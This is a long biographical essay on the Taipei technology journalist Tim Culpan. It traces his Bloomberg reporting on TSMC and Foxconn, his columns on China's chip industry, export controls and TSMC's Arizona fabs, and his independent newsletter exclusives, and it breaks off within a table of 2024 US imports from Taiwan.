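# Tim Culpan's career: Bloomberg reporter in Taipei, technology columnist and independent newsletter writer

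## Economics training and reporting for Bloomberg News in Taipei, to 2015

Tim Culpan is a technology journalist in Taipei who writes about the Taiwanese companies that make most of the world's advanced chips and much of its computer hardware. He has lived in Taiwan since about 2000 and joined Bloomberg, the financial news company, in 2006. According to Ghost Island Media, a Taipei podcast producer that interviewed him around the Computex trade show in June 2026, he spent ten years at Bloomberg as a technology reporter, to 2016, and eight as a columnist, to 2024. He has worked independently since, and his newsletter has been called Culpium since January 2025.

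### TSMC, Foxconn and the Taipei beat

Two companies appear throughout Culpan's work. One is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co., or TSMC, a foundry that makes chips designed by customers such as Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. It makes them in factories called fabs, on thin discs of silicon called wafers that each hold many chips. When TSMC began in 1987, the big American chip companies made their own chips, and a company that only manufactured them was a fairly new idea. In a November 2024 podcast interview, Software Engineering Daily's *TSMC and the Geopolitics of the Chip Industry with Tim Culpan* (2024), Culpan traced TSMC's success to a founding rule that it would never compete with its customers. The rule seemed minor at first, but it later allowed TSMC to make chips for companies that compete fiercely with one another, and even for Intel.

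In the same conversation, Culpan gave another reason rivals have found TSMC hard to catch. A new process node, or generation of chipmaking technology, arrives roughly every two years and builds on the one before, so a latecomer cannot skip earlier nodes. In the Metacast transcript, he compares the engineers who develop a node to a head chef writing recipes, and the factory staff to the cooks who follow them around the clock. The largest cost is equipment, and wages matter less than outsiders tend to assume. In 2024 TSMC was buying about $30 billion of equipment a year, which goes out of date in about five years.

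Foxconn works at the other end of production, as a contract manufacturer that builds products other companies design and sell. It trades on the Taiwan Stock Exchange as Hon Hai. It is best known for assembling iPhones, but it also assembles the servers that run AI systems. A long chain of lesser-known firms connects TSMC and Foxconn. Culpan described it to Ghost Island Media by following a chip through Taiwan: TSMC makes the chip, TSMC or a specialist such as ASE packages it, Gigabyte mounts it on a circuit board, Delta Electronics supplies the power system, and Foxconn, Quanta or Wiwynn assembles the server.

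A technology reporter in Taipei therefore covers American companies through the people who build their products. Bloomberg reported in August 2012 that Apple and Qualcomm had each offered TSMC more than $1 billion to reserve production for their smartphone chips, and that TSMC had turned both down. According to Engadget's *Apple, Qualcomm tried to purchase exclusive access to TSMC chip production* (2012), Apple had a strong motive because Samsung, its rival in phones, was then making the main chip in every iPhone and iPad.

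### Training and the years before Bloomberg

Culpan majored in economics and finance, and as an intern at Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade he analysed the country's trade with Europe. He described this training in *Introducing the World's Most Powerful AI-Buildout Tracking Tool*, an April 2026 Culpium newsletter post that introduced an index of Taiwanese suppliers' revenue. He never took a job as an economist or statistician, he wrote, because "journalism was always going to be my career path."

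Culpan credits economics, and econometrics (the statistical study of economic data), with much of how he finds stories. Taiwan suits a reporter with that background because its listed companies must publish their revenue every month, by the 10th of the following month, while companies in most countries report quarterly. The figures must include sales from factories abroad. A sudden cut in orders from a large customer can show up in a supplier's monthly revenue well before either company publishes its quarterly accounts. Culpan was launching a statistical product when he wrote this, so he had some reason to play up the statistics. But he also said he had kept a rough index of the technology supply chain for his own use for more than a decade, which would mean he started it no later than the end of his time as a reporter.

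It is less clear how he came to technology in particular. Bernard Leong asked him this about a minute into a 2015 podcast interview, Analyse Asia's *The Foxconn Group with Tim Culpan*, but the show notes give only the question.

The date of his arrival in Taiwan also varies slightly between accounts. Culpan told Software Engineering Daily in late 2024 that he had lived there for 25 years, which gives 1999. *The Story of How TSMC Came to Dominate the World* (2021), an episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, says he had reported from Taipei for over 20 years by January 2021. The 2026 interview again gives 25 years, probably a round number. An arrival between 1999 and 2001 fits all of them. According to the 2024 biography, he had covered chips and electronics for 25 years, 18 of them at Bloomberg, so he had covered them for about seven years before the company hired him. None of these biographies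 names an earlier employer.

### Asking the same questions at Computex

In those years Culpan went to Computex, the computer trade show that Taipei has hosted since 1986. He called the 2026 show his 26th, and he remembers seeing a crude smartwatch there in about 2004, a decade before they were common.

The show has keynote speeches by famous chief executives, specialist forums, and an exhibition floor where Taiwanese manufacturers display their products. Culpan goes for the floor, because he can watch the speeches online, the forums are narrow, and the person at a booth is often the engineer or product manager who built the product on display. He told Ghost Island Media that he asks everyone what they worked on over the past 12 months, what is new, what the biggest challenges were, and what the two of them will be talking about next year.

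The method depends on asking competitors the same question. The organisers place similar companies side by side, so he can ask five or six in a row. If only one engineer complains about heat, the fault may be in one product, but if the whole row does, heat is probably the industry's problem that year. He also hears this from the people whose job is to fix it. In the next row the problem may be moving data between servers. The method resembles a small survey with a fixed questionnaire, as one might expect from an economics graduate, and it turns up problems that a chief executive on a stage has little reason to dwell on.

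The routine also has limits, because exhibitors have products to sell and customers to protect, and engineers who all supply the same few American companies may share blind spots. A reporter can use their answers to decide where to look, but still needs documents or other sources to establish what a particular company is doing. Culpan described the routine in 2026 as a long-standing habit, and it may have been looser in his first years at the show.

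### Foxconn and Terry Gou, 2010

The fullest example of his work as a reporter is a long profile of Foxconn and its founder, Terry Gou, which Bloomberg Businessweek published in September 2010. Frederik Balfour in Hong Kong and Culpan in Taipei wrote it together (Balfour and Culpan, 2010). Eleven Foxconn employees had died by suicide earlier that year. The company, which then had more than 920,000 workers in China and almost no experience with foreign reporters, hired the public-relations firm Burson-Marsteller. The two reporters told readers that giving the magazine access was part of the firm's plan. They saw factory floors and dormitories at the Longhua campus in Shenzhen, met suicide helpline staff, and spent three hours with Gou.

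Gou conceded that he had not treated the first three deaths as a serious problem. He changed his mind after the fifth, in March, but the company began a full crisis response only in late May, after the ninth. It then set up a counselling centre with 100 trained staff and raised factory pay in Shenzhen by 30 percent, to 1,200 yuan ($176) a month.

Much of the article explains how Foxconn makes money, and the explanation still holds up well. Gou started in 1974 with a $7,500 loan from his mother and made plastic knobs for televisions. He moved on to connectors, then computer cases, then whole products, and kept making the parts. Balfour and Culpan used a cheap Nokia phone, the 1209, as an example. Foxconn companies or affiliates made about 70 percent of its components, including the casing, speaker, keypad connector, circuit board and display. Because parts carried high margins, Foxconn could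 do the final assembly for very little, or even at a loss, and still profit from the phone. A competitor that only did assembly had no profit from parts to fall back on.

The reporters also showed how far Gou would go for a large customer. As the iPhone 4 neared production, Apple and Foxconn found that its metal frame could be cut only by a slow machine normally used for prototypes. Apple refused to change the design, so Gou ordered more than 1,000 of the machines at $20,000 each, when most companies owned one.

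They calculated the effects of the pay rise, which would have been useful in much of the coverage of the scandal. One brokerage expected the higher wages to cut Foxconn's earnings per share by about 5 percent in 2010 and 12 percent in 2011. A price increase of 1 percent on most finished products, or $4 on an expensive iPod, would have covered the added cost.

The article is weaker on the workers. Balfour and Culpan concluded that Foxconn treated its employees better than most factories in China did, and that their complaints were not starkly different from those many people have about their jobs. They had interviewed more than two dozen employees, some in internet cafés and dormitories, and no supervisor sat in on the interviews held at work. Nobody seemed afraid to talk. They also quoted several critics, including a man who had joined a one-day strike over toxic fumes and was still wearing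 the paper mask he had protested against. But two dozen people is a tiny sample of a campus of 300,000, and the company had arranged the visit to repair its reputation. Outside opinion was better evidence, particularly from China Labour Bulletin, a workers' rights group in Hong Kong that had no reason to flatter Foxconn. Its spokesman called the company's regime repressive but still preferred it to a small workshop that might not pay at all.

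Reactions to the profile divided along the same line. Gizmodo's *An In-Depth Look at the Factory That Makes the iPhone Possible* called it the most thorough look at the company to date and expressed amazement at the unmonitored interviews. Vice's *Meet the 20-Somethings Who Made Your Computer* was drier, and remarked on how "cheerily" Balfour had reported that the workers did not much dislike their jobs. It did not mention Culpan, and the joint byline does not show who wrote which part.

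Bloomberg got a second story out of its access to Gou. Three days before the profile appeared, Bloomberg Businessweek's *Foxconn Chairman Terry Gou Cuts Growth Target as Size Brings ‘Biggest Challenge’* (2010) reported that he was cutting the company's long-term target for annual sales growth from 30 percent to 15 percent. This was probably bigger news for investors than the profile. Analysts expected Hon Hai to take in about $85 billion that year, against $63 billion for Apple, its most famous customer, and a company that large could hardly keep growing 30 percent a year.

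### Explaining Foxconn in 2015

Five years later Culpan discussed Foxconn again, this time as an expert interviewed by Analyse Asia. By then Apple accounted for just over half of Foxconn's revenue. He covered the company's patents, robots, displays and factories in Brazil and Mexico, and explained that it had won the iPhone business by initially accepting losses.

This differs slightly from the 2010 profile, which described cheap assembly as a permanent arrangement subsidized by the parts business. Here Foxconn took losses to win a new customer, as it had done before. In 1998 Dell insisted that Gou make its computer cases in the United States, so he bought a company in Kansas City. The plant lost money, but a former Dell purchasing chief told Balfour and Culpan that it "bought a ticket into the Dell business." The two tactics also work together, since profits from parts allow a company to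 wait longer for a new customer to become profitable.

He was interested in who ran Foxconn as well as what it made. Gou had told Bloomberg in 2010 that he had a succession plan and might announce it in three years. The notes to the 2015 interview record no succession plan and a mainly Taiwanese board, whereas TSMC's was international. They also describe the structure under Gou, in which a subsidiary, FIH Mobile, built phones for Xiaomi and Huawei, and an affiliate, Innolux, made the displays. Leong also asked whether Foxconn could build a car, at a time when Apple was rumoured to be planning one.

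In December 2015 Bloomberg reported that Apple had quietly opened a laboratory in Longtan, about 50 kilometres from central Taipei, where at least 50 engineers and other workers were developing screens for iPhones and iPads. Bloomberg drew on people who knew the building and, according to TweakTown's *Apple opens secret lab in Taiwan to develop new display tech*, on records from the building's management and Taiwan's economics ministry. The South China Morning Post's *Apple opens ‘secret’ lab in northern Taiwan to develop new displays* credits Bloomberg without naming a reporter, as Engadget did with the TSMC story of 2012, so neither story can be attributed to Culpan as certainly as the Foxconn profile. Both are good examples of what the Taipei beat could produce, and the Longtan story shows how local records could help reveal a project Apple had kept quiet.

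## Columnist at Bloomberg Gadfly and Bloomberg Opinion, 2016 to 2024

By February 2016 Culpan had moved from reporting to writing a technology column for Bloomberg Gadfly, a commentary site that Bloomberg had launched in November 2015. *Bloomberg Gadfly debuts on Sunday* (Roush, 2015) reports that the site began with about two dozen journalists, who wrote quick analyses of 400 to 800 words. Subscribers to Bloomberg's financial terminal got each piece 15 minutes before it appeared free online. Most pieces included charts and data.

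Gadfly columnists could start from public facts, whereas a reporter in Taipei had to uncover new ones, such as Apple's offer to TSMC or its laboratory in Longtan. But columnists had to explain quickly what the facts meant and publish the opinion under their own names. Culpan told Ghost Island Media in 2026 that writing is how he thinks, and that in his columns "you can kind of see me thinking out loud."

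In January 2018 Bloomberg decided to combine Gadfly with Bloomberg View, which published more general commentary on politics and other subjects, to form Bloomberg Opinion. Executive editor Tim O'Brien said on Twitter that the company was only consolidating its commentary and was still hiring, according to *Bloomberg to combine Gadfly, View into one site* (Roush, 2018). Gadfly's writers became Bloomberg Opinion columnists, and Culpan kept that job until 2024.

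### From Foxconn to the chip rivalry

Bernard Leong interviewed Culpan several more times in these years. In the early 2016 Analyse Asia episode *The TSMC Group with Tim Culpan*, they first discussed Foxconn's $5.1 billion offer for Sharp, the Japanese display maker, and whether the two companies' cultures would clash. They spent most of the half hour on TSMC, including its dependence on Apple, which brought TSMC $8 to $15 in revenue for every iPhone sold. The show notes list cars and the Internet of Things for TSMC's next five years but do not mention the US or Chinese government.

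Foxconn still took up about 24 of the 38 minutes in Analyse Asia's *Foxconn and TSMC in 2018 with Tim Culpan*. By then it had bought Sharp and was planning a factory in Wisconsin, and FIH Mobile had lost $525 million in 2017. Foxconn had also failed to buy a large part of Toshiba's chip business, which Culpan thought made it harder for the company to add value for Apple. TSMC got about 11 minutes, mostly on the handover from its founder, Morris Chang, and a recent computer virus.

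By 2023 the interviews focused on the rivalry between the United States and China. In Analyse Asia's *China & Taiwan Tech Giants in a Fragile Global Supply Chain*, Leong asked about Huawei, the Chinese phone and network company; SMIC, China's largest foundry; and the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the United States. Foxconn came up mainly as a company that might have to move production out of China. Leong chose the questions, so the interviews are only a rough guide to what interested Culpan, but his columns also shifted toward this rivalry.

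Culpan also wrote about other subjects. Of 20 of his columns that the Japan Times ran between July 2021 and January 2023, seven concerned hacking or cybersecurity, three concerned chips and three the Tokyo Olympics. Another was about Masayoshi Son, founder of the investment company SoftBank, who could find an upside to almost any setback. When Elon Musk said in 2022 that nobody could know how many of Twitter's accounts were bots, Culpan replied with a column on how to count them. A few weeks later, Culpan built a bot and wrote about it.

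### China's chip industry

Culpan was sceptical of China's efforts to make its own advanced chips. In August 2022 he explained why in *China has painted itself into a semiconductor corner*, which the Indian newspaper Business Standard reprinted. Chinese authorities had just announced several corruption investigations connected with the industry. The Big Fund, a state fund that invests in chip companies, was among the institutions under most scrutiny.

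By Culpan's figures, China had spent more than $100 billion over 20 years. The Big Fund had done well as an investor, buying into at least 23 chip companies between 2014 and 2019 and starting to sell after their share prices soared. But SMIC had hardly narrowed the gap with its rivals. In December 2014 it made its first Qualcomm phone processor at 28nm, just over three years after TSMC did something similar. In 2022 it appeared to have reached 7nm, which TSMC and Samsung had been mass-producing for four years.

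That 7nm chip, which SMIC made for mining bitcoin, was the best evidence against him, and he took it seriously. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, had examined it. Culpan replied that a novice cook will eventually produce a couple of good soufflés, but a chipmaker has mastered a process only when almost every chip works (a high yield) and it can repeat the result in large quantities. He saw little evidence that SMIC could do either.

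A year later Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7nm processor from SMIC. Culpan, in *How Huawei built a 5G smartphone, despite US blockade* (2023), called this "evolutionary rather than revolutionary." He quoted the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who said the bitcoin chip had already shown what SMIC could do. Culpan had played down that chip the year before, but now he used it to explain why the phone was no great surprise. The phone's processor was also more complex than the bitcoin chip. Huawei could not have stocked shops with a few samples that happened to work, so Culpan's 2022 doubts about scale look too strong.

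Culpan was right, however, about how far SMIC still had to go. TSMC had begun shipping 7nm chips five years earlier, so SMIC was no closer to TSMC than in 2014. When Beijing launched a third round of the Big Fund in May 2024, Fortune (2024) described the first two as a mixture of successes and scandals, a slightly kinder verdict than Culpan's.

### Export controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to the equipment and software needed to make chips at 14nm or below. In *US Chip Restrictions on China* (2022), Culpan wrote that the rules "may arguably have commercial and geopolitical merit," a weaker endorsement than the "Right Call" in the headline. He focused more on the stock market's reaction. Shares in Lam Research, an American equipment maker, had fallen 12 percent in two days, which was understandable because 31 percent of its sales came from China. TSMC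 got only 10 percent of its revenue there, yet its Taipei shares fell as much as 7.1 percent in one day, their biggest intraday drop in 27 years. Culpan concluded that investors were also worried about a chip glut and a coming recession, and that the new rules had given them another reason to sell.

Huawei's phone led Culpan to a more basic criticism. Washington wanted to stop China from making chips beyond a certain level, but it restricted machines, and a factory can get more out of a machine than its maker intended. Chipmakers mark out circuits by exposing silicon to light, and SMIC could use older equipment to repeat the exposure four or more times, producing finer features than a single exposure allows. This takes more tools and slows production, though Culpan thought the extra cost was marginal. He compared the rules to a ban on jet engines that can reach a certain speed, which an aircraft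 maker could get around by fitting four weaker engines.

He did not conclude that the controls had failed. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most important of these machines, could still send some equipment to China until the end of 2023, so the controls had not yet had their full effect. He thought SMIC might reach 5nm with the tools it had but was very unlikely to get further.

*Who's afraid of the Huawei Mate 60 Pro?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, quoted the jet-engine comparison and drew a firmer conclusion, arguing that Washington should expect such workarounds and tighten the rules each time one appeared. Repeated exposures also cause more defects, and the writer expected Chinese companies to lose market share over time because of costlier, slightly older chips. One reader pointed out that Huawei had probably been developing the phone before the October 2022 rules took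 effect. This is also a fair objection to Culpan's column, because he used the phone to judge those rules.

### TSMC, Arizona and the CHIPS Act

Culpan thought the same rivalry had already ended TSMC's neutrality. In *TSMC Chose the US. Now It Must Handle China*, he argued that the company had sided with the US well before Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei in August 2022 and met its chairman and its founder. An American rule had stopped TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, one of its largest customers. Its revenue from China had fallen 30 percent in 2021, and it was building a fab in Arizona.

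The CHIPS Act would restrict TSMC further. A company that took the subsidy could not significantly expand chip production in China except at 28nm or older, and 28nm chips brought in only about 10 percent of TSMC's revenue. Culpan concluded that TSMC would remain everybody's foundry, "Except China's." That was an overstatement, because China still provided 10 percent of TSMC's revenue when he wrote about export controls two months later.

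Culpan also doubted that the subsidies would give the United States what it wanted. He pointed out in *US Focus on Chips Could Prove to Be a Fatal Flaw* that a finished wafer is useless until someone has cut it up and packaged the chips. Most of that work happened in Asia, as did most production of the screens, cables and connectors that go into a device with the chips. His argument about American security also included Foxconn. Because the company assembled as much as two-thirds of all iPhones and made thousands of kinds of components, he thought the United States would still depend on it even if every TSMC fab moved to American soil.

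He put numbers to the argument in December 2022, after President Joe Biden visited the Arizona site and said it could be a game changer. TSMC had just announced a second fab there and raised its budget to $40 billion. In *Sorry, USA, $40 billion won't buy chip independence*, which Advisor Perspectives (2022) republished, Culpan compared the planned output of the two fabs, 600,000 wafers a year, with TSMC's total. The company was on track to make 15.4 million wafers in 2022, and its capacity had been growing by 8.1 percent a year. Four more years at that rate gives:

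15.4 million × 1.081⁴ ≈ 21 million wafers in 2026

600,000 ÷ 21 million ≈ 2.85 percent

Culpan estimated that Apple alone used up to 20 percent of TSMC's capacity, about seven times what Arizona would make. He wrote that TSMC would have to spend around $1 trillion to supply all its American customers from American fabs. He did not show how he calculated that figure, but it is about right on his assumptions. American companies provided 64 percent of TSMC's revenue, and 64 percent of its output would be about 22 times the Arizona plan. At the same cost per wafer, that would require roughly $900 billion. This probably slightly overstates the need, since American customers buy the more expensive chips and so account for a smaller share of wafers than of revenue.

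Culpan accepted that making some advanced chips in the United States was better than making none. But TSMC's research and planning would stay in Taiwan, and a Chinese attack would cut the Arizona fabs off from the expertise they needed.

### Testing the Arizona forecast

A few months later, in 2023, he told Analyse Asia that TSMC's announced plans would put less than 5 percent of its capacity in the United States. He expected the plans to grow, perhaps from two fabs to six, but thought the U.S. share would be about 7 percent, or possibly 10, even at the maximum. He added that "it won't be the leading edge."

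The plans grew much more than that. By late May 2026, when Ghost Island Media interviewed Culpan, TSMC had committed $165 billion to the United States. He said his sources expected another pledge within months that would take the total past $200 billion. In July TSMC added $100 billion and at least four more fabs, bringing the total to $265 billion, according to *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026).

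In May, Culpan said the United States would have a "low to mid single digit" percentage of TSMC's capacity once the company had built every fab it had announced and those still only rumoured. It is hard to see why this estimate was lower than the 7 to 10 percent he had allowed for a smaller site in 2023. TSMC has also expanded elsewhere, which would hold the American share down, but this time he gave no wafer counts that would allow the estimate to be checked.

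C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said before the July 2026 expansion that about 30 percent of the company's capacity at 2nm and more advanced nodes would be in Arizona when the site is complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*. His figure seems to contradict Culpan only because Culpan was counting everything TSMC makes, including chips on nodes a decade old or more.

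Both can be right. If 2nm and newer nodes made up a tenth of TSMC's total capacity, Arizona's 30 percent of them would be 3 percent of the total, and if they made up a fifth, it would be 6 percent. Those nodes would have to exceed a third of total capacity to push Arizona above 10 percent on their own, although its older 4nm and 3nm lines would add something. A Bloomberg Intelligence chart reproduced by the Wisconsin School of Business also puts Arizona below 10 percent of the total. His 2023 ceiling therefore looks reasonable, at least for the plans before July 2026. Arizona would exceed the lower 2026 estimate sooner, as the newest nodes take up more of TSMC's production.

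His remark about the leading edge has held up less well. Taiwan is still clearly ahead for now. On its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC expected a steep increase in 2nm production, while its first Arizona fab was still ramping up 4nm chips, two generations older. But 30 percent of the most advanced capacity would be a large share, and Culpan now predicts a narrower lead. He told Ghost Island Media that each new process will start in Taiwan and reach Arizona after a short and shrinking delay, while the fundamental research will stay in Taiwan.

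The 2.85 percent he calculated for 2026 was probably too high. It assumed the second fab would be running by then, but TSMC won't start moving equipment into it until the last quarter of the year, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026).

### Whether Taiwan took the American chip industry

In July 2024 Donald Trump, then running for president, told Bloomberg Businessweek that Taiwan had taken America's chip business. The Taipei Times (2024) published a reply under Culpan's name. The South African site TechCentral credited the same text to another Bloomberg columnist, Lionel Laurent. But Culpan has since said that he wrote columns on the subject, and he makes much the same argument.

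The reply was mostly history. In 1976 the Radio Corporation of America licensed its chip technology to Taiwan for a fee, and United Microelectronics, one of the first companies to make chips for outside customers, grew out of that programme. Morris Chang, an American citizen and former senior executive at Texas Instruments, founded TSMC about a decade later, and Intel was an early customer. In the 1990s young American chip designers could not find a factory at home, so Taiwanese foundries made their chips. Taiwanese companies then spent more than $250 billion on factories, while American manufacturers fell behind. Taiwan still had less than a quarter of the global chip market, a smaller share than the United States, though it made more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips.

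This is a good answer to the charge of theft, since Taiwan paid for the technology and American companies chose to buy from it. Taiwan's economics minister, Kuo Jyh-huei, made a similar point in September, telling reporters that American companies order the chips and still earn the highest gross margins (Fortune, 2024). The argument is a weaker answer to Americans who simply regret that the factories are abroad, a concern Culpan had taken more seriously when he wrote about the risk of war.

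Trump was still repeating the claim in May 2026, and Culpan's answer had become bolder. He told Ghost Island Media that Taiwan had saved the American chip industry, which was under heavy pressure from Japan in the 1980s. His best example was AMD, which sold its factories but was held back by a contract with their new owner, GlobalFoundries. When the contract ended, AMD moved to TSMC, and by his account its revenue quadrupled in three years. AMD's chip designs presumably deserve some of the credit, but it could not have sold so many chips without a factory able to make them.

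## Leaving Bloomberg and starting a newsletter, 2024 to 2025

Culpan left Bloomberg in 2024, probably between late July and September. On 22 July, the Taipei Times still described him as a Bloomberg Opinion columnist in a note below his reply to Trump about Taiwan's chip industry. In September he was asking other news outlets to credit him as an independent journalist. Neither source gives his exact departure date or a reason for leaving.

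Culpan started his newsletter before he left Bloomberg, on Substack, a platform that writers use to publish and sell newsletters. In *Welcome to Tim Culpan's Substack*, he told subscribers to expect about one free email a month, because his job at Bloomberg Opinion limited his outside work. In another early post, he asked his first readers to vote in a poll and warned them that he might ignore the result. He cited the idea of "One Thousand True Fans," that an independent writer or artist can live on a small number of devoted supporters. The poll was probably about where he should write next, since one reader answered that where he published mattered less than being able to read him.

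The newsletter was called Tim Culpan's Position until January 2025, when he renamed it Culpium. *Culpium is a Finalist for the SOPA Journalism Awards* (2025), published that May, says it had launched barely six months earlier. This doesn't quite match his own posts, which show that the name was four months old and that he had been publishing exclusives as an independent journalist for nearly eight months. He may have been counting from November 2024, the month of the article that the judges had nominated.

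### Apple's processor in Arizona

His first big exclusive came in September 2024. In *Apple Mobile Processors Are Now Made in America. By TSMC* (2024), Culpan reported that TSMC's new Arizona fab was already making the A16, which Apple had introduced two years earlier in the iPhone 14 Pro. TSMC's target for production there was the first half of 2025. The fab was making the chip in "small, but significant, numbers" on the same improved version of the 5nm process that TSMC used for the A16 in Taiwan. Output would rise considerably once TSMC finished the second stage of the fab.

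People Culpan did not name told him all of this, and also that Arizona's yield was slightly behind Taiwan's and would probably catch up within months. TSMC's spokeswoman, Nina Kao, told him only that the project was "proceeding as planned with good progress" and declined to discuss customers or products.

Culpan did not know which device the chips were for, and guessed at a new iPad or the next iPhone SE. He admitted that six months earlier he had expected Apple to start with something less important, such as the chip in its AirPods earphones. He thought the news mattered because Apple had instead picked the most advanced chip it could make in the United States, when a minor one would have been safer.

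The post is only a few paragraphs long. Culpan remarked that news outlets normally pad out such reports with history, and he left it out. He then asked any outlet that used the story to link to it and suggested the wording "independent journalist Tim Culpan reported." Bloomberg had put its name and distribution behind his earlier work, but now he had to ask for credit himself. PhoneArena's *One of Apple's mobile application processors is being built in the U.S* (2024) called him an independent journalist and former Bloomberg columnist, which was close to the wording he had suggested. It also said he thought the chip could go into the next iPad mini, but he had written that the mini was perhaps not the one, since it was due around October.

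A second exclusive that month was about Nvidia's GB200 servers, which use its Blackwell AI chips. The Information had reported in August that a fault would delay the chips by three months or more. In *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December* (2024), Culpan reported that Nvidia and TSMC had solved the problem and that the first server racks would ship in early December, about a month later than originally planned. His sources said companies further down the supply chain were already receiving samples to test. Nvidia, Foxconn and Quanta declined to comment. Culpan had covered most of these companies for Bloomberg, and his contacts among them were probably more useful to a one-man newsletter than they had been to a large newsroom.

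### AMD and the Apple Watch

In October, Culpan reported in *AMD to Make High-Performance Chips at TSMC Arizona Next Year* (2024) that TSMC had a second customer in Arizona. He called the news even more important than the Apple story because it brought the United States closer to making AI hardware entirely on its own soil. But he noted that wafers for both companies would still have to be flown back to Taiwan for packaging until Amkor, a packaging company that had just agreed to work with TSMC in Arizona, opened its plant there. Tom's Hardware's *AMD to reportedly become TSMC's next major customer in Arizona* (2024) credited "independent journalist Tim Culpan," as he had requested.

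AMD confirmed the main point six months later, in April 2025, when it announced that it had successfully tested its fifth-generation EPYC server processors at the Arizona fab. It described itself as a lead customer there for high-performance computing. This is the best independent support for any of his early Arizona reports. The support for his reporting on Apple is weaker. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited the site in October 2025 to announce that TSMC was making Nvidia's AI chips there, Culpan (2025) wrote in *Culpium is Back* that Apple's chips had come first, but he was repeating his own reporting.

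That autumn he also published a two-part investigation, *AMD Split Shackled Chipmaker for a Decade, Investigation Shows*, for which he went through more than a thousand pages of earnings reports, securities filings and wafer contracts. He concluded that AMD's 2008 deal with its former factories, which he later described to Ghost Island Media, had cost the company billions of dollars before the restrictions ended in 2019. He presented the deal as a lesson for Intel, another American chipmaker with its own factories.

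Culpan wrote about the Arizona fab again in January 2025. According to *Apple Doubles Down with Second Chip at TSMC Arizona* (2025), it was now also making AMD's Ryzen 9000 processor and a chip for the Apple Watch. Culpan was "99% sure" that the watch chip was the S9, which derives from the A16 and which TSMC made in Taiwan on the same family of processes.

The post first gave the AMD chip's codename incorrectly as "Grand Rapids." Anton Shilov, who did not recognise the name, suggested in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona allegedly now producing AMD's Ryzen 9000 and Apple's S9 processors* (2025) that a source had misspoken and meant Granite Ridge, a codename AMD used. Culpan put a correction at the top of the post, changing the name to Eldora.

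AMD's April statement named only the EPYC, so it doesn't settle whether Culpan was right about the Ryzen. The company can use the same silicon in desktop and server processors, so the two accounts may well be compatible. But the Ryzen 9000 is a PC processor, and if it was the first AMD product made in Arizona, the October report was premature to treat AMD's arrival as a step towards American AI hardware.

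Culpan also reported that the finished part of the fab could process about 10,000 wafers a month, shared among the three products, and that the second part would raise that to 24,000. The higher rate equals 288,000 wafers a year, a little under half the 600,000 he had used in 2022 for the first two Arizona fabs together. His sources thought late equipment might hold up the second part. He warned readers not to call this a delay, since TSMC had until the end of March to meet its target.

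Hiring was also difficult. TSMC had just invited staff in Taiwan to apply for a couple of hundred jobs in Arizona, although it wanted to recruit locally and local employees there already outnumbered those from Taiwan.

### The spin-off forecast

At the end of the January post, Culpan wrote that American pressure would very likely force TSMC to eventually turn its Arizona business into a separate company. TSMC would own all of it at first, then perhaps list it in New York and gradually reduce its stake. The new company would license TSMC's technology, because he saw no hope of it developing the most advanced processes alone. He placed this "way into the future," but in February, after Trump threatened to tax Taiwanese chips, he wrote that he might need to shorten his timeline.

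So far, American pressure has led TSMC to put more of its own money into Arizona, including the $100 billion it added in July 2026, which is nearly the opposite of what Culpan predicted. When Ghost Island Media asked him in spring 2026 about TSMC's strategy abroad, he said the company would keep expanding in Arizona and did not mention a spin-off. He never gave a date, so the forecast could still come true, but the shorter timeline looks like a mistake.

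### DeepSeek and the hedge fund

Culpan published two long opinion pieces in the first week of February 2025. The first, *Deepseek is More Wall Street Than Silicon Valley* (2025), was about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose models seemed to match OpenAI's at a fraction of the cost. Culpan called it asinine to argue, as many commentators did, that this proved American restrictions on chip exports had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

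Culpan's own explanation was that DeepSeek had grown out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that traded using mathematical models. Such a fund collects a great deal of data, discards most of it and bases its trades on the rest. Spending on computing and staff reduces its profits, so it has a reason to economise. He thought DeepSeek had brought the same habits to AI, partly by learning from the output of models that other companies had paid to build. He also thought its real costs were much higher than the widely quoted $6 million.

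Culpan offered two main pieces of evidence against the chip explanation. First, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that a technique for reducing the memory its models needed came from a young researcher who was summarising existing designs, and that a team then spent several months making it work. Second, Culpan argued that if the restrictions had caused the breakthrough, the larger Chinese companies Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance should have made it first.

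The comparison is the better of the two, though a large company with more chips in stock would have felt less pressure to save them. Culpan quoted Liang as saying that the company's problem had "never been money, but the ban on high-end chips." He fairly used this to show that DeepSeek had not escaped the restrictions, but it also complicates his argument, because a company that short of chips has a strong reason to use them efficiently. The hedge fund may explain why DeepSeek was good at economising, but the restrictions may still have made the need to economise more urgent.

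He was more confident that censorship was a flaw DeepSeek could hardly fix. He thought a model could learn mathematics without information about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre but could not properly explain Deng Xiaoping's southern tour of 1992, and that such gaps would prevent it from reaching general intelligence. A reader replied that Chinese models running on a local server had answered questions about Tiananmen freely. If that is typical, the companies were filtering the answers afterwards, and the models still contained the information. One reader's test is weak evidence, but Culpan had offered no evidence that the information was missing from the training data.

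### A tax on Taiwanese chips

The second piece, *How a TSMC Tax Would be a FAFO Move for the US* (2025), dealt with Trump's threat to impose a tariff of up to 100 percent on Taiwanese chips. Culpan opposed tariffs in general but accepted that some had worked. India had taxed imported electronics and gained assembly plants because it already had workers, factories and several companies able to expand, but the United States had only TSMC for the most advanced chips.

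He then worked out what a tariff would cover, using American trade data and the customs codes that Nvidia, AMD and Intel publish for their products:

| Imports from Taiwan, 2024 | Value |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone chips | $10 billion |
| Graphics processors, modules and subsystems | $22.6 billion |
| Fully or partly assembled systems | $23.6 billion |

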